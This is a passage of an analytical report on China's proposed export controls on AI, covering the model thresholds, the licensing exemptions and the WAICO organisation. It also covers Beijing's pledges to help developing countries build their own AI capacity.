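The proposed bans cover AI that generates and alters malicious code, models of any size trained on what Chinese law terms "core data" (the category most closely tied to national security), and high-performing agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Restricted technologies include AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, the design of AI chips, and models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

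The ministry's spokesperson explained the exceptions in some detail, in CCTV News' *Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the export catalogue* (2026):

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A new open release from China | Automatic licence |
| A website, app or online software service, or an API (a connection between a customer's software and the developer's servers) | Outside the controls |
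| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| A Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Other local deployment abroad, such as on a customer's servers | Licence |

An automatic licence should arrive almost as soon as a company applies, but the requirement would still let the ministry learn about each new release beforehand and change the terms later. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is not cutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can.

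### Which models the draft would catch

According to Rong (2026), in *No getting away: China's "AI ban" shakes the world*, the ministries proposed three numerical tests for large models, and meeting any one is enough. The tests are training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the top ten in the world.

The first two can give very different answers for the same model. A common approximation is:

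training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are words or pieces of words. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model may be a small part of the total. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token, about two when the model processes the token and about four more when training adjusts the parameter.

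Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25, FLOP, which is under a fifth of the limit. Reaching 10^26 would take about 167 trillion tokens. But the draft would still cover the model if it had 2 trillion total parameters. The parameter test therefore covers the kind of model that Chinese companies have favoured because they are short of chips.

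Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the second limit. Its predecessor K2 used about 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. If K3 used the same proportion, it would have about 90 billion active parameters, and training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the compute limit. The proportion and the number of tokens are assumptions, but with that many tokens, K3 would have to use about a fifth of its parameters for each token to reach the compute limit.

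Rong also applied the tests to several other models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten, so it would meet the third test. Whether the controls apply depends mostly on whether a model's weights are public. K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max would all fall outside the controls, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 would be covered.

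Caixin pointed out in *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026) that the exemption does not extend to their successors, which would need the automatic licence even if they were open. The ranking test is also less predictable than the other two, because competitors' releases can move a model into or out of the top ten.

Small models are far below the limits. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, so the 14-billion-parameter version that Sunbird used took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of the compute threshold. A similar model released next year would probably need no licence unless its developer had trained it on sensitive data. Small models like this matter most to many projects in developing countries.

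### Beijing's defence and Li's promises

The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country, region or company. The government has amended the catalogue several times since 2001, and the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Analysts quoted by Global Times said the additions were necessary to keep core technologies from leaving the country, and that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

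On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. English-language reports made this sound like official approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted a translation saying the companies had "obtained" rights, but the Chinese text says only that they completed registration, the open releases and the licensing. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out that people abroad could already use DeepSeek. The episode suggests that registration is quick, but it reveals little about how officials will treat licence applications under the final rules.

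Yuyuan Tantian also contrasted China's technical thresholds with America's practice of sorting buyers by country. The contrast is partly fair, because the draft does not name an adversary, and a model that needs a licence for Kenya also needs one for the United States. But the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had already used the 10^26 figure for closed models, while exempting open ones entirely. The ministry also promised a preference based on membership, with easier exports among members of WAICO, the organisation Li proposed, when they need the technology for capacity building or joint work.

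When Li spoke at Wuzhen less than three weeks after the announcement, he opposed a "digital iron curtain" and promised technology transfer to the Global South. The draft is largely consistent with his opposition to a curtain, because it leaves online services alone and lets open models avoid its controls easily. It conflicts more directly with his promise, because the catalogue regulates technology transfer. A health ministry in Nairobi could use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet without any Chinese licence, but Baidu would need one to install the full model on the ministry's own servers. Baidu or Beijing could later switch off the online version, but not the installed one.

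Li has accepted that some security concerns are legitimate, which allows for such controls, but they are harder to reconcile with his 2025 warning against "controls and restrictions". The commerce ministry defended the draft by noting that all major economies control such exports to some degree and that China was following international practice. It also cited the danger of AI-written malware in the wrong hands, an argument close to the one American officials make about chips. Yuyuan Tantian went further, describing the catalogue as a way to intercept particular technology transfers and to give China more say over international rules.

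If the final catalogue keeps the automatic licences and officials issue them promptly, most developing countries will notice little change. Countries that want a strong closed model under their own control have the most at stake, and the promise of easier terms gives them a practical reason to join WAICO.

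## Training, projects and a new organization for developing countries

### Access as a question of development

Chinese diplomats usually describe the AI help they offer poorer countries as capacity building, which makes access a development issue, like schools or electricity. Few governments would vote against helping poor countries to learn, whereas a UN resolution against American chip controls would divide its members. The framing also lets China speak as one developing country among many, and it puts the emphasis on open models and engineers, which China can spare.

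In September 2026 Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, gave a warning about monopoly similar to Li's. He told officials from developing countries that conflict would grow if "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolised AI resources, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). He wanted to help those countries develop AI for themselves, which he contrasted with one-sided giving.

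A month later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that every country had "the right to possess the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese version is weaker, with Guo saying only that all countries should obtain these capabilities. He also called for respect for "digital sovereignty", the idea that each state decides how to run its own networks and data. The phrase appeals both to governments that want to keep medical records in the country and to governments that censor.

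In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a non-binding resolution, proposed by China, on cooperation in AI capacity building. More than 140 countries took part, according to ai-ethics-and-governance.institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024).

That September, foreign minister Wang Yi announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan with ten actions under five headings. In the same speech, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that judging others solely by one's own values "would only create division and obstacles". He probably meant Western efforts to tie AI cooperation to democracy and human rights.

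The Chinese government issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day of Li's 2025 speech. In it, the government asked countries to build clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity faster, and to train more people. It also invited governments, companies and researchers to work together through "a cross-border open-source community", according to a report reproduced on a law professor's blog, lcbackerblog (2025). These requests were addressed to everyone, so they did not commit China to building a particular data centre or training a set number of people.

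Another plan, from July 2026, comes closer to offering compute. It calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services", according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), but the article includes no quantity or price.

### Xi's pledges of July 2026

Xi was more specific at WAIC in July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he pledged that over the next five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. China would also develop AI application centres with the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN in South-East Asia, CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean, BRICS, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a mainly Asian security and economic group.

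The training pledge amounts to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of about 130 developing countries if shared equally. Eight officials a year who can write a sound software contract or test a model for errors would make a difference in a small country such as Togo, but they would have little effect in Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people. Assuming each place costs $10,000 for travel, lodging and teaching, China would spend a modest $50 million over five years.

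Huawei has agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, four times as many as Xi promised to train across the whole developing world. Yao (2026) describes this and many other agreements in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a survey from Fudan University in Shanghai. The two figures may cover very different kinds of training, though, since a short online course is much cheaper than a seminar in Beijing.

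Xi did not give a budget, size or opening date for the six regional centres. One may not be new, because he had already announced a BRICS AI centre in October 2024.

### Delivery by late 2026

| Pledge | Progress by late 2026 | Figures still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training places | One six-day workshop, with participants from 37 countries | Number of people trained |
| Six regional AI centres | No announced opening since the pledge, as far as public reports show | Sites, budgets and dates |
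| MAZU in 30 countries | Seven countries by April 2026, before the pledge; a new version for Djibouti in July | Which 30 countries, and whether the first seven count |

China had been running AI capacity-building workshops since September 2024, when participants from nearly 40 countries attended the first in Shanghai. The third, in October 2025, had 38 participants from 21 countries, according to Yao. They studied industrial uses, ethics and governance, and visited companies and research institutes. A week-long workshop can help officials understand policy choices but cannot teach them to build or maintain a model.

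The fourth workshop took place at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning presented it as an immediate step towards the promised 5,000 places, according to the state-run newspaper Legal Daily. China would need about 26 workshops a year of the 2025 workshop's size to keep that promise. It can probably do so by adding AI to many of the seminars its commerce ministry has long run for foreign officials. The final count would then depend heavily on which seminars Beijing classifies as AI training.

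The evidence is better for MAZU. A trained AI weather model needs far less computing power than conventional forecasting, so it suits weather services with little money. Yao reports that by April 2026 the China Meteorological Administration had deployed the system in seven countries, including Pakistan and Solomon Islands. More than 40 countries had cloud-based applications, and 153 countries and regions received some of its data products.

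If a cloud-based application counts as use, China had met the target of 30 countries before Xi set it. If the pledge means a system adapted to each country, 23 countries were left in April. Xinhua reported that China handed over a "Djibouti version 2.0" at WAIC. Judging by the "2.0", this was probably an upgrade, so it may not have added a country. These figures don't measure how often warnings reached people in time.

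In October China released a progress report on its 2024 plan at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Guo said the report set out two years of results, experience and examples, but he gave no numbers when he introduced it to reporters.

Some of the projects in Yao's survey match the diplomats' description well. A joint centre with China helped Laos produce LaoAI, a national model trained on Lao text and released in September 2025. The two countries are also working on computing infrastructure. In Brazil, China Agricultural University and the National Institute of the Semi-Arid Region run a laboratory on machinery and AI for family farms. Chinese institutions have also supported AI training for a first group of 125 teachers in Colombia, especially those from remote areas.

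Many other entries are ordinary commercial projects. Yao includes Tencent's plan to spend more than $150 million on cloud infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, which can afford its own data centres. Another entry is an AI system for inspecting power lines in Brazil, operated by a subsidiary of China's State Grid. Both projects may be useful to the host country, but they do not show that poorer countries are getting something they could not have bought.

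### WAICO and its members

China wants WAICO, the organisation Li proposed in July 2025, to be the permanent institution for this work. Governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly former Soviet communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. The main functions listed are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open source, and they do not include lending money or supplying chips.

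The regional figures for the founders come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more governments signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Founding signatories, 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
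|---|---|---|
| Asia | 12, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10, including Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

The founders in the table add up to 28, one short of the full number. The missing founder may be China, if Reuters left it out of the Asian count. Later signatures bring the total to 37.

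The United States has not signed, and the named signatories include no European Union member. The absences in the Global South are more awkward for Beijing. By the end of July, about 40 of Africa's 54 countries and most of Latin America had not signed. Mexico and Argentina are not among the published names. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran did sign, but they have few other suppliers because they are under heavy American sanctions. Brazil and Indonesia are better evidence of WAICO's appeal because both can also deal with American companies.

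China says all countries are welcome to join, but no further signature, ratification or budget appears to have become public by early December. For now, the most concrete benefit of membership is the commerce ministry's promise of easier technology exports between members, which depends on a catalogue still in draft.

China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies are not very encouraging. It turned the World Internet Conference into an international organisation in 2022, but governments still settle most questions about the internet elsewhere. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016, did much better, with Britain, France and Germany among its founders. Its $100 billion in authorised capital gave governments a strong reason to join, whatever they thought of Beijing. WAICO would need to offer something comparable, such as computing time or engineers who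 stay for years.

### What the recipients say

At the September workshop, Renan Gaya, who directs data structuring and AI at Brazil's Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services, warned that AI could deepen old inequalities and "create new forms of technological dependence" unless countries acted together. He said countries should build their own capacity or at least reduce their dependence on others, according to China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026). He also praised his hosts, saying that by sharing open-source models and knowledge "China helps others build their own capacity". He did not say whether his warning applied to Chinese suppliers, but he did not limit it to American ones.

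South-East Asian leaders made similar points at WAIC. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, said that China's initiatives had strengthened capacity building in developing countries, and he wanted AI that respected national sovereignty. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said that emerging economies must contribute to AI as well as consume technology from elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

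Ethiopia's innovation ministry said that joining WAICO reflected the country's "growing commitment to artificial intelligence", as quoted in Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). In the reported statement, the ministry did not mention any particular project or sum of money that Ethiopia expects in return.

Researchers whom Xinhua interviewed after Xi's speech were more positive. A dean at Kigali Independent University in Rwanda credited China's open models and training with making AI more balanced and inclusive. A digital-governance specialist at the University of Antananarivo in Madagascar thought exchanges between universities, companies and governments would speed up innovation and narrow the gap between countries. Renato Balderrama, of the Mexican research centre CIDE, said other countries could learn from China's experience.

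Chinese state media collected all these comments, mostly at or around events that China hosted. Guests at such events tend to be polite, and editors choose whom to quote. The comments are good evidence that recipients want skills and a say in how AI develops, but they don't reliably show how satisfied recipients are with what they have received.

### Dependence and the alternatives

Critics say China's help will replace dependence on American technology with dependence on Chinese technology. Yao's survey acknowledges this danger and says cooperation should avoid it. But several projects the survey praises for their autonomy show how it could happen. The Cambodian company ByteDC uses Huawei's cloud system to run what the survey calls a sovereign cloud for government departments and banks. The data can stay in Cambodia, but the software updates, spare parts and much of the expertise come from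 Huawei. In Malaysia, Skyvast Cloud runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese AI chips, so a buyer there depends on China for both the models and the chips.

Singapore's national AI programme has already switched models once, building an earlier version of its South-East Asian language model on Meta's Llama and a later one on Alibaba's Qwen. The risk of lock-in is greatest for governments that buy their chips, cloud and training from the same Chinese company. They can reduce it by requiring data formats that other suppliers support and by training staff on more than one system.

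The political criticism concerns the rules that come with the technology. Chinese companies will have an advantage in public tenders if WAICO's members adopt standards close to the companies' own. Governments can also invoke "digital sovereignty" to reject outside criticism of how they use AI on their own citizens. An organisation with Belarus and Iran among its members is unlikely to press any government about surveillance, though membership alone does not make a government more repressive.

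China's defenders can reply that many poor countries have no cheaper offer. The American offer is largely commercial, because the export programme and Pax Silica help countries buy from American companies or join their supply chains. In September 2024 the Biden administration and eight American companies announced more than $100 million for AI in developing countries, which is probably more than Xi's training places will cost. The Trump administration has since closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and focused on exports. American companies still offer a good deal for free, including chatbots and some open models.

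The UN mainly offers developing countries a say in AI governance rather than equipment. It has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres has also asked for a $3 billion global fund for AI, which depends on voluntary contributions. He does not treat WAICO as a rival. He attended the signing and said at WAIC the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Li had said something very similar there a year earlier.

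The argument from price is strongest for services that a poor country could not otherwise get, such as MAZU in Solomon Islands or a Lao-language model. It is weaker for open models, which anyone can download without an agreement with Beijing. For a government, a Huawei cloud with a low initial price may still be poor value if changing supplier ten years later means rebuilding the whole system.
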